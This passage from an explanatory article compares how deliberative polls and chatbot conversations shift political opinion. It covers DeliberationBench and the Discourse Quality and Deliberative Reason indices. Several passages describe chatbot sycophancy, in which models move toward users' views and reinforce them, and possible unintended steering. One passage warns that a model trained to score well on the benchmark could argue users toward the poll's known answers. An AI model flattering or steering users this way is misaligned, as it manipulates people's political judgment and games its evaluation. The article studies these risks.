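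*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes later experiments that made a firmer comparison. Researchers in Finland randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform with automated moderation instead. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions, and a trial in Nepal mostly supported the result. These trials suggest that automated moderation can replace a human moderator without much effect on how opinions shift, though people could still have reasoned better in one condition than another. More than 30,000 people had used the platform by the end of 2025.

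The platform's most ambitious early test was a second national poll, America in One Room: Climate and Energy, in 2021. NORC recruited 962 people to deliberate online in 104 small groups and 661 others as a control group. Each speaker had 45 seconds before the next person in the queue took over. The software prompted people who had not spoken and intervened when someone used uncivil language, but it left some decisions to the group, such as whether it had covered the arguments and was ready to move on.

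The deliberators' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 policy questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On many proposals, support among Republicans rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more favourable to a new generation of nuclear power plants. The organisers combined 27 of the most divisive questions into a single score, and answers to 22 of them changed significantly relative to the control group.

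They also measured knowledge of climate change, worry about it, and agreement with four statements about how serious a problem it is. All three rose among deliberators. Only the knowledge scale is a straightforward test of what people learned. A score can't show whether greater worry is an appropriate response to the facts or a response to alarming talk.

### Voting a year later

In October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections, the organisers surveyed both groups again. They asked how important climate change was to people's votes and which party should control Congress. Among people who had deliberated a year earlier, those who gave climate more weight were more likely to want Democratic control, which makes sense given the parties' positions. The two answers were hardly related in the control group.

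The effect of deliberation on party preference depended on how important people considered climate. Among those who considered it the most important issue, the deliberators were about 10% more likely than the controls to favour Democratic control, while among those who still thought it unimportant, the deliberators were 23% less likely to do so. The organisers ran the same analysis for crime and for democracy, which the groups had not discussed, and found that deliberation did not change how either issue related to people's choice of party.

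The organisers call this deliberative voting, because people connected their vote to their view of an issue. It is some evidence of more coherent judgment, and the effects of a single event rarely last a year. But spending hours discussing climate policy may also make people think of it more readily when choosing a party, whether or not they reasoned well about it. The comparison with crime shows that the effect was specific to the topic, but both explanations predict that.

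The organisers used causal mediation analysis to trace how the effect came about. Suppose deliberating raises someone's knowledge score by *a*, and each extra point of knowledge raises the importance they give to climate when voting by *b*. The indirect effect of deliberation through knowledge is then *a* × *b*. They tested six such routes, through knowledge, belief and worry, each measured over two periods. Five routes had a significant effect on how much climate mattered to people's votes, but only three significantly affected which party they wanted to control Congress. The method assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the intermediate step and the vote. That is a strong assumption here, since someone growing more interested in politics might both learn more about climate and think harder about voting.

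### Is a changed opinion a better one?

Opinion change alone is weak evidence of better judgment. Someone who studies the briefing, listens to her opponents and keeps her original view has deliberated just as well as someone who switches sides, but she adds nothing to the net change in opinion.

The choice of briefing material is one possible source of error. A committee can check that each proposal has arguments for and against it, but it may overlook an argument that none of its members knows, or give a weak argument the same space as a strong one. In America in One Room, opinion on immigration moved to the left and opinion on several economic proposals moved to the right, so a general partisan slant in the briefing would not explain the whole pattern. In the climate poll, however, nearly every answer moved in the same direction, which could result from either accurate information about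 a real danger or a slanted briefing. Organisers could test whether the choice of material matters by commissioning two briefings from different teams, having the same committee approve both, assigning groups to them at random, and comparing the groups' final opinions.

The participants may also have learned everything from the briefing, with the discussion adding nothing. Neither American poll can rule this out, because neither had a group that received only the briefing. Fishkin and colleagues point to earlier experiments that separated the parts of a deliberative poll and found little or no change of opinion among people who received only information. Those experiments support the case for discussion, but they covered other topics and settings. They also tested information given without any discussion, so they provide little evidence about a chatbot that answers a person's own questions.

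Inviting people at random does not produce a random sample of participants if busy or uninterested people decline. Tessler and colleagues note that the time involved can leave well-resourced groups over-represented. Organisers try to counter this by paying participants and covering travel. Meeting online helps some people who care for children or live far away, but Gelauff and colleagues warn that it can exclude people with poor digital skills or no quiet room at home, and that it makes attendance less predictable. Uneven attendance weakens the claim that the rest of the public would have reached the same judgments, although it doesn't make the participants' own judgments worse.

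Social pressure is harder to detect, because its effects can look like persuasion. Goyal and colleagues looked for signs of both in a 2021 poll of 617 people from American colleges and universities. An LLM coded 6,232 statements from 116 discussions for the position they supported, how well the speaker justified it, and whether the point was new to the group. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal later moved further towards it. The same pattern held, a little less strongly, for members who had stayed silent on that topic. The link was stronger in groups whose members justified their positions better, but not in groups that raised more new points.

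The role of justification suggests that people were responding to reasons, since conformity would depend only on how many others supported the proposal. But justification, as coded, included examples and anecdotes, and a moving anecdote can be a poor guide to policy. The study also had no control group, and groups that were already warming to a proposal may have defended it better.

### Like-minded groups and mixed groups

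The best-known risk from social pressure is group polarisation, in which a group becomes more extreme in the direction it already leans. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two causes. Members of a group that leans one way hear more arguments for that side, and people who want to fit in shift towards what seems to be the group's position.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 Colorado citizens discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from mostly liberal Boulder and people from mostly conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives became more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), a later account of the research, adds that opinions within the groups became more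 alike and that even the views people gave anonymously became more extreme.

The anonymous answers matter because deliberative polls rely on confidential questionnaires to protect people from social pressure. Confidentiality lets people disagree with the group privately, but it doesn't expose them to arguments that nobody in the room made, and it may come too late for someone who has already adopted the group's view. A person who talks only to a sycophantic chatbot is in much the same position as a liberal in Boulder, even if nobody else sees her answers.

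Researchers who work on deliberative polls looked for the same effects in the 21 polls mentioned earlier, which included 372 small groups and 139 policy issues. Taking each group's discussion of each issue as one case gave them 2,601 cases. With opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, they calculated three quantities:

- Homogenisation, *H* = *s*<sub>before</sub> − *s*<sub>after</sub>, where *s* is the standard deviation within the group. It is positive if members become more alike.
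- Polarisation, *P* = *S* × (*m*<sub>after</sub> − *m*<sub>before</sub>), where *m* is the group's average and *S* is 1 if the group starts above 0.5 and −1 if it starts below. It is positive if the group moves towards the extreme it started nearer to.
- Domination, *D* = *R* × (*m*<sub>after</sub> − *m*<sub>before</sub>), where *R* is 1 if the socially advantaged members start above the group's average and −1 if they start below. It is positive if the group moves towards the initial views of its men, or of its richer or better-educated members.

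The researchers reasoned that homogenisation, polarisation and domination should each occur in well over half the cases if social pressure drove the changes, and in about half if people mostly weighed the arguments. Homogenisation occurred in 59.5% of cases, but the average fall in the standard deviation was only 0.013. Polarisation occurred in 45.4%, so groups moderated slightly more often than they became extreme. Domination occurred in between 44.7% and 48.5%, depending on which kind of advantage the researchers considered.

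These results are consistent with the Colorado findings because the groups were so different. Deliberative polls mix people at random and give them arguments from both sides, which removes much of the imbalance that Sunstein describes. The comparison shows that discussion need not push groups to extremes, and that the mix of people and arguments deserves as much attention as the discussion itself. It can't show which design feature explains the different results, since several vary at once.

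The three quantities can also fail to show that an AI facilitator has nudged every group in the same direction. Suppose one group starts with an average of 0.4 and another with 0.6, and a slanted briefing raises both by 0.1. The first group has moved towards the midpoint, so its *P* is −0.1. The second has moved away from it, so its *P* is 0.1. The average *P* is zero, as it would be if the briefing had no effect. Researchers therefore also need to check the net change against a control group and examine what the facilitator told people.

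## Comparing chatbot conversations with deliberative polls

Participants in a deliberative poll get a vetted briefing, a panel of experts and a discussion group, while someone who asks a chatbot about tax policy gets none of these. But if a poll has already covered the same proposals, researchers can compare how opinions change in the two settings. Hewitt and colleagues built DeliberationBench to make this comparison, using the polls as the standard.

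### How the benchmark works

The benchmark's 65 proposals cover 12 topics and come from four polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 Americans. Twenty-nine come from the America in One Room series and concern taxes, benefits, energy and voting. One of these would give every adult $1,000 a month. The other 36 come from the 2023 Meta Community Forum, which the lab ran with Meta, and concern chatbots. For example, participants rated whether a chatbot should draw on users' past conversations without telling them.

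Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person was randomly assigned a topic and a model, rated the topic's proposals from 0 to 10, chatted with the model, and rated the proposals again. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest chatted about travel. The travel group mattered most for the proposals about chatbots, since using a chatbot on any subject might change people's views of chatbots.

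The researchers wanted to test the models as people normally use them, so they told the models only to keep their name and maker secret. Models instructed to persuade usually shift opinion more. Each participant's chat window already contained an editable opening message, which asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner and help them "explore my own views on this". A chatbot may respond by drawing out what the person already thinks, and so may disagree less than if someone asked it whether a wealth tax works.

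### Average shifts in the same direction

After participants discussed their topic, their ratings had moved by an average of 0.94 points on the US policy proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals, counting movement in either direction. The average in the 21 deliberative polls described earlier was about 2 points. Those polls covered other issues and left more time between surveys, so the difference doesn't show how much more a weekend of discussion changes people's ratings than ten minutes with a chatbot does.

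The main analysis used the average shift on each proposal. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support, or lose less of it, among people who discussed them with a chatbot. The association was statistically significant for the US policy proposals (*p* = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (*p* = 0.01). A *p*-value of 0.02 means that if the two sets of shifts were unrelated, chance would produce an association at least this strong about 2 times in 100. The travel group showed no significant association (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26). Among people who discussed the proposals, the association also held within groups defined by party or by initial opinion.

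These *p*-values don't measure the strength of the association, but in a standard test that treats the proposals as independent, both would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.4, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At that correlation, the polls' shifts would account for less than a fifth of the variation in the chatbots' shifts. This estimate is rough because some proposals overlap. For instance, three concern the same voting system in local, state and congressional elections.

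The six models had similar effects on opinion. In separate tests for each topic, the models differed significantly only on emission targets (*p* = 0.01), and that difference was not significant after correcting for the 12 tests. Even if the models had identical effects, there would be about an 11% chance of at least one result that extreme. However, only about 43 people discussed any given topic with any given model, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences. Participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities, yet the two had similar effects. How much people like a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

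Kroner Dale and colleagues find the similarity between models encouraging. It would be less encouraging if the models shared a bias, because switching to another chatbot would then give people little protection. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compared 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters. It found that the models' overall partisan preference was small because their extreme views on particular topics cancelled each other out. A benchmark therefore needs to check individual proposals as well as the overall pattern. Newer models have since replaced all six that Hewitt and colleagues tested, and the new models may not resemble the old ones or each other.

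### Why matching averages can hide growing disagreement

A simple example shows what a correlation between average shifts leaves out. Suppose five proposals each start with equal numbers of supporters, who rate them at 7, and opponents, who rate them at 3. One sample takes part in a deliberative poll and another talks to a chatbot:

| Proposal | Average shift, poll | Average shift, chatbot | Supporters and opponents after poll | Supporters and opponents after chatbot |
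| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1.0 | +0.4 | 7.5 and 4.5 | 7.9 and 2.9 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.2 | 7.0 and 4.0 | 7.7 and 2.7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 6.5 and 3.5 | 7.5 and 2.5 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.2 | 6.0 and 3.0 | 7.3 and 2.3 |
| E | −1.0 | −0.4 | 5.5 and 2.5 | 7.1 and 2.1 |

If *x* is a proposal's average shift in the poll and *y* is its average shift with the chatbot, the correlation is

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²],

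where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages across the five proposals, both zero here. The top line comes to 1.0 and the bottom line to √(2.5 × 0.4), which is also 1.0, so the correlation is perfect. Yet the gap between supporters and opponents shrank from 4 points to 3 in the poll and grew to 5 with the chatbot.

The correlation is also unaffected by any shift that applies equally to every proposal. If the chatbot had made everyone half a point more favourable to every proposal, its shifts would have been +0.9, +0.7, +0.5, +0.3 and +0.1. The correlation with the poll would still be 1, although the chatbot would have raised support for D and E while the poll lowered it. Researchers can detect this by counting the proposals on which the two shifts have the same sign, and by comparing the average shift with that of a control group.

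### What noise does to the correlation

Random error usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Even if a chatbot has a fixed average effect on support for a wealth tax, a sample of a few hundred people will give a figure somewhat above or below it, and so will the sample in the poll. These errors are unrelated, so they blur whatever pattern the true effects share. The usual approximation is

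observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of poll shifts × reliability of chatbot shifts),

where reliability is the share of the variation between proposals that reflects real differences and not sampling error.

About 255 people discussed each topic. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points and the true average shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2 across proposals, the standard error of each average is 2/√255, or about 0.125. The reliability of the averages is then 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.125²), or about 0.72. If the poll's shifts are equally reliable, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.58. Hewitt and colleagues are therefore right that their estimates probably understate the association.

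The same reasoning weakens the comparison with the travel group, which had only about 85 people per topic. On the same assumptions, the reliability of its shifts would be about 0.46, and the true correlation of 0.8 would show up as about 0.46. Any association was therefore harder to detect in the travel group. A direct test of whether the two groups' correlations differed would be more convincing than finding a significant correlation in one group but not the other.

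### Missing depolarisation and the sycophancy explanation

Opinions spread out slightly after the chatbot conversations. The standard deviation of people's answers rose by 0.11 on the US policy proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, whereas the polls had lowered it by 0.13. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls (*p* = 0.02) but hardly changed after the conversations (+0.03, *p* = 0.71).

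Deliberation may explain less of the contrast in spread than it seems to. People who answer the same survey twice tend to converge even without deliberating. Goyal and colleagues found that, across all four countries in the 2023 Meta forum, the variance of answers (the square of the standard deviation) fell by a median of 9.3% among deliberators and 5.8% among people who only filled in the surveys. The rise in spread after the chatbot conversations is also uncertain, because it did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (*p* = 0.07). It is safer to conclude that the conversations failed to bring people together than that they drove people apart.

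Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, though they did not test this explanation. A Republican in a deliberative poll has to answer Democrats who support the proposal. A sycophantic chatbot would instead find reasons for whatever the user already believes, so supporters would hear more arguments in favour and opponents more against.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people considered controversial topics, some of them by discussing the topics with a standard or personalised chatbot. The participants' opinions barely moved, but the chatbots' positions shifted towards the participants', especially when the chatbot was personalised. A chatbot that shifts like this offers little of the resistance that might moderate someone's views. But the study provides no evidence that participants became more extreme when the chatbot moved towards their position.

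The gap between the parties barely grew, but this is weak evidence against the explanation that chatbots simply reinforce people's starting positions. Democrats and Republicans start on different sides of many proposals, so reinforcement should widen the gap. However, the standard deviation of opinions rose by only 0.11 from about 3 points, a stretch of less than 4%. The same stretch would widen a party gap of 2.5 points by about 0.09, which the study could not reliably distinguish from the observed 0.03.

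Disagreement can also harden opinions. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. The results suggested that moderates were easier to convince, while people with more extreme views sometimes became more set in them when the chatbot disagreed. If moderates change their minds and committed opponents don't, opinions can move further apart even without flattery. This finding was exploratory, and the chatbots had instructions to persuade, unlike those in DeliberationBench.

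The effect of agreement may also depend on which political side the chatbot appears to be on. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans talked to chatbots that were presented as being on their own political side or the opposing one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. People felt warmer towards the opposing party after a chatbot from that side agreed with them, and less warm towards their own party after a chatbot from their own side disagreed. Agreement therefore doesn't always make people more partisan, although feelings about parties are a different outcome from the spread of opinion on policy.

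A better test would randomly assign people to one of three versions of the same chatbot: one left unmodified, one told to agree with the user, and one told to give the best case against the user's view. If sycophancy explains the missing convergence, opinions should converge most among people who heard the opposing case. Measuring how much people changed places within the range of opinions, as Goyal and colleagues did, would also help show whether any wider spread came from entrenchment or reconsideration.

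### From similar shifts to legitimate influence

Hewitt and colleagues argue that influence in line with a fair procedure is, other things equal, more desirable than influence that isn't. This modest claim still depends on why the opinions of poll participants and chatbot users shifted in similar ways. The best explanation would be that both groups encountered the same good reasons. If someone opposes faster growth in nuclear power because they overestimate the waste, an expert panel and a chatbot might both correct the mistake.

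People may also shift in the same direction just from thinking about the issue on their own. Hewitt and colleagues say their travel group rules this out, but people who spend ten minutes describing a holiday aren't thinking about emission targets. Another group that wrote about the topic alone, like the one Li and colleagues used, would show whether the chatbot's contribution mattered.

Deliberative polls may also favour certain views. *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) examined 65 survey statements on which participants in earlier polls had significantly changed their views, and found that they tended to move towards more cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist positions. One possible reason is that asking a group to look for the common good brings collectivist values to mind. Another is that some conservative judgments, such as blaming people for their own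 misfortune, are uncomfortable to voice in a mixed group. If chatbots favour the same views, perhaps because of how developers train them, the opinion shifts they produce will match those in the polls even where neither reflects better reasons.

The pattern means that the benchmark's neutrality needs checking, but it doesn't prove that the polls are biased. The sample was small and left out every statement on which opinion had stayed the same. The shifts were also strongest on statements of fact, where people may simply have learned something. A match with the benchmark would be more persuasive if it held both on proposals where the poll moved opinion to the left and on those where it moved opinion to the right, and the 2019 poll includes some of each.

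The standard can also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the poll, and they expect some of the remaining proposals to need new polls soon. The 36 chatbot proposals are particularly likely to be outdated. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) notes that within a year of the 2023 forum, generative AI had moved beyond chatbots to agents, which carry out tasks for people. A chatbot might therefore move opinion away from an old poll's results because its information is more current.

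All the data came from Americans. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024), the 2023 forum had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, so researchers could repeat the chatbot experiment on the same proposals in the other three countries. That would not fully address Hewitt and colleagues' deeper worry that deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democratic thought. People in communitarian or Confucian traditions may have other ideas about what makes influence desirable.

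At its best, a chatbot might also do better than the poll. Suppose the poll's briefing left out a drawback that an expert would consider decisive, and the chatbot explained it accurately. Chatbot users' opinions could then move in the opposite direction from poll participants', and the chatbot would score worse on the benchmark for giving the better explanation. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large difference, and they are most concerned about differences that benefit the company behind the model. Such conflicts of interest could arise on questions like whether chatbots should use people's past conversations without telling them. The poll is not fully independent on these questions either, because Meta, which makes Llama, helped run it.

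### A warning sign, not a target

Kroner Dale and colleagues accept many of these limits. They don't claim that a correlation of 1 would be the best result, partly because they have to assume that another random sample would have changed its mind in much the same way. Researchers could partly test this by splitting the small groups in each poll into two random halves and correlating the halves' average shifts. If those shifts correlated only weakly, even a chatbot that influenced people exactly as the poll did would get a modest score.

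Kroner Dale and colleagues consider a correlation near zero or below to be the useful result, because it would be a reason to look more closely at what a chatbot is telling people. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model makes people's beliefs more accurate and whether it represents different viewpoints fairly.

They also warn developers against training models to score well on the benchmark. A model rewarded for matching the polls could learn to steer people towards the known answers. For example, support for giving every newborn a savings bond, one of the proposals in the benchmark, fell sharply in the 2019 poll. The model could improve its score by arguing against savings bonds to everyone who asked, whether or not its arguments were good.

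Even when the benchmark is used only as a check, it needs a new experiment with thousands of people for each generation of models. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to develop simulated users, validate them against data from real people, and run a human experiment only when the simulation produces an unusual result. The validation would have to cover the spread of opinion as well as the average shifts, because a simulation that got only the averages right would miss the main difference that Hewitt and colleagues found between talking to a chatbot and taking part in a poll.

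## Scoring the discussion and the reasoning behind it

A shift in opinion doesn't show how well people reasoned, even when opinion moves the same way after a deliberative poll and a chatbot conversation. Two measures assess reasoning more directly. The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) scores what people say to one another. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) uses surveys to check whether people who agree about the reasons also agree about the policy, and does not assess how they talked.

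### How the Discourse Quality Index works

The political scientist Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published the DQI in 2003 to code parliamentary speeches. It builds on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that people should settle public questions by giving each other reasons, without coercion or manipulation. Li and colleagues adapted it for the group chats in their experiment on reflection. They first set aside messages that didn't engage with the policy, such as greetings, then scored each remaining message on seven dimensions and added up its scores.

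Suppose three people are discussing whether the police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. One writes, "I think the police should be allowed to use it." The second suggests using the cameras to find missing children, and the third replies, "Finding missing children is a good use for it, and you're right that speed matters. But live cameras scan everyone who walks past, so even a small error rate means innocent people get stopped. People may also avoid protests if the police can identify them on the spot. Could we allow it only with a warrant, when someone's life is in danger?"

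| Dimension | Scoring | First message | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | 0 = ignores what others said, 1 = responds to it | 0 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 = no reason, 1 = incomplete reason, 2 = one complete reason, 3 = two or more | 0 | 3 |
| Content of justification | 0 = interests of a particular group, 1 = neutral, 2 = common good | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for affected groups | 0 = only negative, 1 = neutral, 2 = positive | 1 | 1 |
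| Respect for others' proposals | 0 = only negative, 1 = neutral, 2 = positive | 1 | 2 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 = ignores them, 1 = disparages them, 2 = neutral, 3 = values them | 0 | 3 |
| Constructiveness | 0 = holds a position, 1 = proposes agreement on a different issue, 2 = proposes agreement on this one | 0 | 2 |
| Total | Out of 15 | 3 | 13 |

The first message scores 3 points for neutrality alone. The reply scores 13, although its author might be as firmly opposed to the cameras as someone who wrote only "no". Li and colleagues describe two participants who began and ended the experiment strongly against facial recognition. One wrote mostly short, one-sided anecdotes and averaged 3.80 points per message, while the other also acknowledged the technology's uses and averaged 7.40. Unlike a measure of opinion change, the DQI can therefore give high scores for good discussion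 to people who keep their original view.

But none of the DQI's seven dimensions covers accuracy, so the reply would score just as well if its author had falsely claimed that the cameras misidentify one person in three. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) list the substantive quality of arguments and the sincerity of speakers among the things the DQI doesn't measure. Someone who calls an objection "a great point" and then forgets about it can get the top score for respecting counterarguments.

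Admitting ignorance may even lower a person's score. Li and colleagues found that people who admitted gaps in their knowledge during reflection later had slightly lower scores for justification. It is hard to give two complete reasons for a position while explaining that you don't know how the policy would work, but noticing that you don't know is often a step towards a considered judgment.

### Language models as coders

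Coding thousands of messages by hand is slow, so researchers have tried for years to automate it. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) describes two earlier tools. DelibAnalysis, from 2019, learned to predict simplified DQI scores from hand-coded examples. AQuA, from 2024, uses small language models to score separate aspects of a comment and weights each aspect by how closely it matches experts' assessments.

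General-purpose LLMs can apply a coding scheme from written instructions. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 and eight research assistants rated 30 statements from an online deliberation for qualities such as justification and novelty. The researchers used the average rating from the other assistants as the standard. GPT-4 came closer to this average than individual assistants did, but groups of three assistants came closer than GPT-4 on every quality. Outperforming one assistant is a modest result when assistants often disagree, but many projects can afford only one.

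Li and colleagues used Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to code 10,486 messages three times each. Three people also scored each message in a sample of 108. On the messages that both the people and the model considered relevant, their total scores had a correlation of 0.70 and were within one point of each other just under half the time. For respect towards affected groups, the correlation was only 0.05, although the people and the model gave the same score 73% of the time. The correlation understates their agreement because nearly all messages are neutral about the groups, which leaves little variation to correlate.

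Averaging the scores of all the messages in a discussion reduces random scoring errors, but not a consistent bias toward one style of writing. That bias can distort an experiment's results if the treatment changes how people write.

### Discussion after talking to a reflective chatbot

The experiment by Li and colleagues included 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: live facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. Everyone first read a short neutral briefing. All three members of a group then did the same activity (the reflective chatbot, the writing exercise or the irrelevant video). Afterward, they discussed the policy by text for ten minutes, with no AI in the discussion.

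The chatbot had instructions to help people explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It was not supposed to praise their opinions or argue for a side. One participant supported the Medicaid requirement on the principle that people who receive help should contribute to society. When the chatbot asked how the requirement would work in practice, the participant admitted they had no idea. In the group discussion, this person distinguished the principle from the problems of carrying it out, and warned that the policy could hurt people too ill to work.

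The chatbot groups scored 0.31 SD higher than the video groups, or 0.23 DQI points per message. A typical discussion had about 20 relevant messages, so the difference comes to nearly 5 points, roughly what two more compromise proposals would add. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The chatbot groups' lead over the writing groups was nearly as large (0.27 SD). Writing had no detectable benefit over the video (*d* = 0.05), so giving people questions and time to think was apparently not enough to improve the discussion.

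It is less clear which part of the discussion improved. The chatbot groups gave significantly better justifications than the writing groups, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons. The gains in respect for counterarguments and in constructiveness were not statistically significant.

The estimated benefit was *d* = 0.38 in the 303 groups whose members started with opposing views, but close to zero (*d* = 0.04) in the 88 groups without such disagreement. Perhaps preparing to meet an opponent helps only when the group includes one. However, the confidence interval for the one-sided groups (−0.27 to 0.32 points) included the 0.27-point gain in the mixed groups. Most of the one-sided groups also discussed public broadcasting, which makes it hard to separate the effect of agreement from that of the topic. In addition, the coding scheme gives a message 0 for respecting counterarguments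 when nobody has raised one, which puts one-sided groups at a disadvantage regardless of how they prepared.

Members of one-sided groups also became more extreme during the discussion, much like the Colorado groups that Schkade and colleagues studied. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (the strongest possible view), the average rose from 2.08 to 2.39 in one-sided groups and barely changed in mixed groups. The increase was somewhat smaller among people who had talked to the chatbot, but the difference was not significant.

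Participants' ratings of their own understanding are hard to interpret. Before the group discussion, people who had written alone rated their understanding of the policy 0.20 SD lower than people who had watched the video, but they may not have understood it any less. About 42% of the people who wrote had explicitly admitted a gap in their knowledge while writing, and the drop appeared only in this group. On a simple satisfaction survey the drop would look like harm, even though losing unjustified confidence is an improvement.

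Using Gemma 4 to score the messages creates a problem because it was also the reflective chatbot. After seven minutes with it, people may have picked up some of its style, such as acknowledging the other side before making a point. If Gemma 4 gives higher scores to messages that resemble its own, some of the measured improvement could be a change of style. Li and colleagues also scored the messages with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the two models' scores for whole groups correlated at 0.88. This shows that the scores don't depend on the quirks of one model, but both models may well give higher scores to the same kind of prose.

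To test for this, researchers could have people score messages without knowing which condition each came from, using enough messages to compare the conditions directly. They could also have a model polish the wording of some weak messages without adding reasons, and see whether the scores rise.

### Does equal opinion change rule out steering?

Between the first survey and the last, people's ratings of the policies changed by about the same amount in every condition. On a seven-point scale, the average change in either direction was 0.73 points in the chatbot group, 0.76 in the writing group and 0.79 in the video group. But more of the chatbot group changed their rating before the group discussion, about 30% compared with 23% of the writing group and 17% of the video group. Once the discussion began, the video group's ratings changed more than the chatbot group's.

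Li and colleagues take the equal totals as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. The totals alone can't show this, because they measure how far people moved but not in which direction. Suppose half of the video group moves up by 0.8 points and half moves down by 0.8, while everyone in the chatbot group moves up by 0.8. The average movement is the same in both groups, but average support for the policy is unchanged in the video group and 0.8 points higher in the chatbot group.

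The direction of change is better evidence, and Li and colleagues report that it did not differ between conditions. Participants moved against facial recognition by an average of 0.34 points and against the Medicaid requirement by 0.33, while their average view of public broadcasting stayed about the same. The similarity between conditions makes it unlikely that the chatbot pushed people strongly towards one side on these policies. A chatbot that pushed everyone further towards their existing view could leave the average unchanged, but chatbot users' opinions were not significantly more extreme than those of the video group. The study could still have missed a small push, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that even a carefully designed neutral chatbot might steer people unintentionally.

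The survey between the reflection and the discussion is the best place to look for steering, because other participants have not yet had any influence. For each policy, researchers could compare the direction of change in that survey with the direction of change in the video group. They could also check the transcripts for uneven treatment, since the chatbot was allowed to introduce an opposing consideration and might have given supporters of a policy stronger objections than it gave opponents.

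Anyone who thinks seriously about objections may change their mind before someone else raises them, so early change is not suspicious in itself. But the writers considered the same questions and changed less, so something about the exchange with the chatbot made the difference. It could have been a well-chosen question or a hint in favor of one answer.

### Whether agreement on reasons matches agreement on policy

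*How Deliberation Happens* (2023), by Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, the political scientists who developed the DRI, objects that the DQI concerns procedure and can't show whether people weigh the relevant considerations effectively. The paper looks instead for signs of meta-consensus, a shared understanding of which considerations matter and how they bear on the options. People who share this understanding can still disagree. One person might support facial recognition and another oppose it, while both accept that error rates, privacy and missing children matter, and that a lower error rate would strengthen the case for the cameras.

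The DRI comes from a survey that people complete before and after deliberating. They rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a smaller set of policy options. For example, a citizens' jury in Queensland discussed a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. The considerations included claims that erosion from the road was damaging coral reefs and that the road gave quick access to remote areas. The options ranged from surfacing the road to closing it.

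For a group that has filled in the survey, the calculation is:

1. Take two people and correlate their ratings of the considerations. The usual method is Spearman's correlation, which compares the order in which they place the items. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.
2. Correlate the same two people's rankings of the options.
3. Find the gap between the two correlations, ignoring its sign.
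4. Repeat this for every pair in the group and average the gaps.
5. Multiply the average by 2 and subtract the result from 1.

As Flechtner (2026) gives it in *The Deliberative Deficit*, the formula is

DRI = 1 − (2 / *n<sub>p</sub>*) × Σ |ρ(*C<sub>i</sub>*, *C<sub>j</sub>*) − ρ(*P<sub>i</sub>*, *P<sub>j</sub>*)|,

where *C* stands for a person's ratings of the considerations, *P* for their ranking of the options (their preferences), ρ for the correlation and *n<sub>p</sub>* for the number of pairs. In a group of three, the results might be:

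| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on options | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Cleo | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The average gap is 0.2, so the DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Ana and Cleo disagree about both the reasons and the options, but they lower the score no more than the average pair does, because they disagree about the options roughly as much as they disagree about the reasons. A pair who agreed on every consideration but ranked the options in unrelated orders would have a gap of 1 and lower the score much more.

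*Deliberative reason index* (Niemeyer and Veri, 2022) presents the index as a way to evaluate the outcome of a deliberation without an outside standard for its content. This makes the index attractive for value questions, such as those about facial recognition.

### Reading the scale

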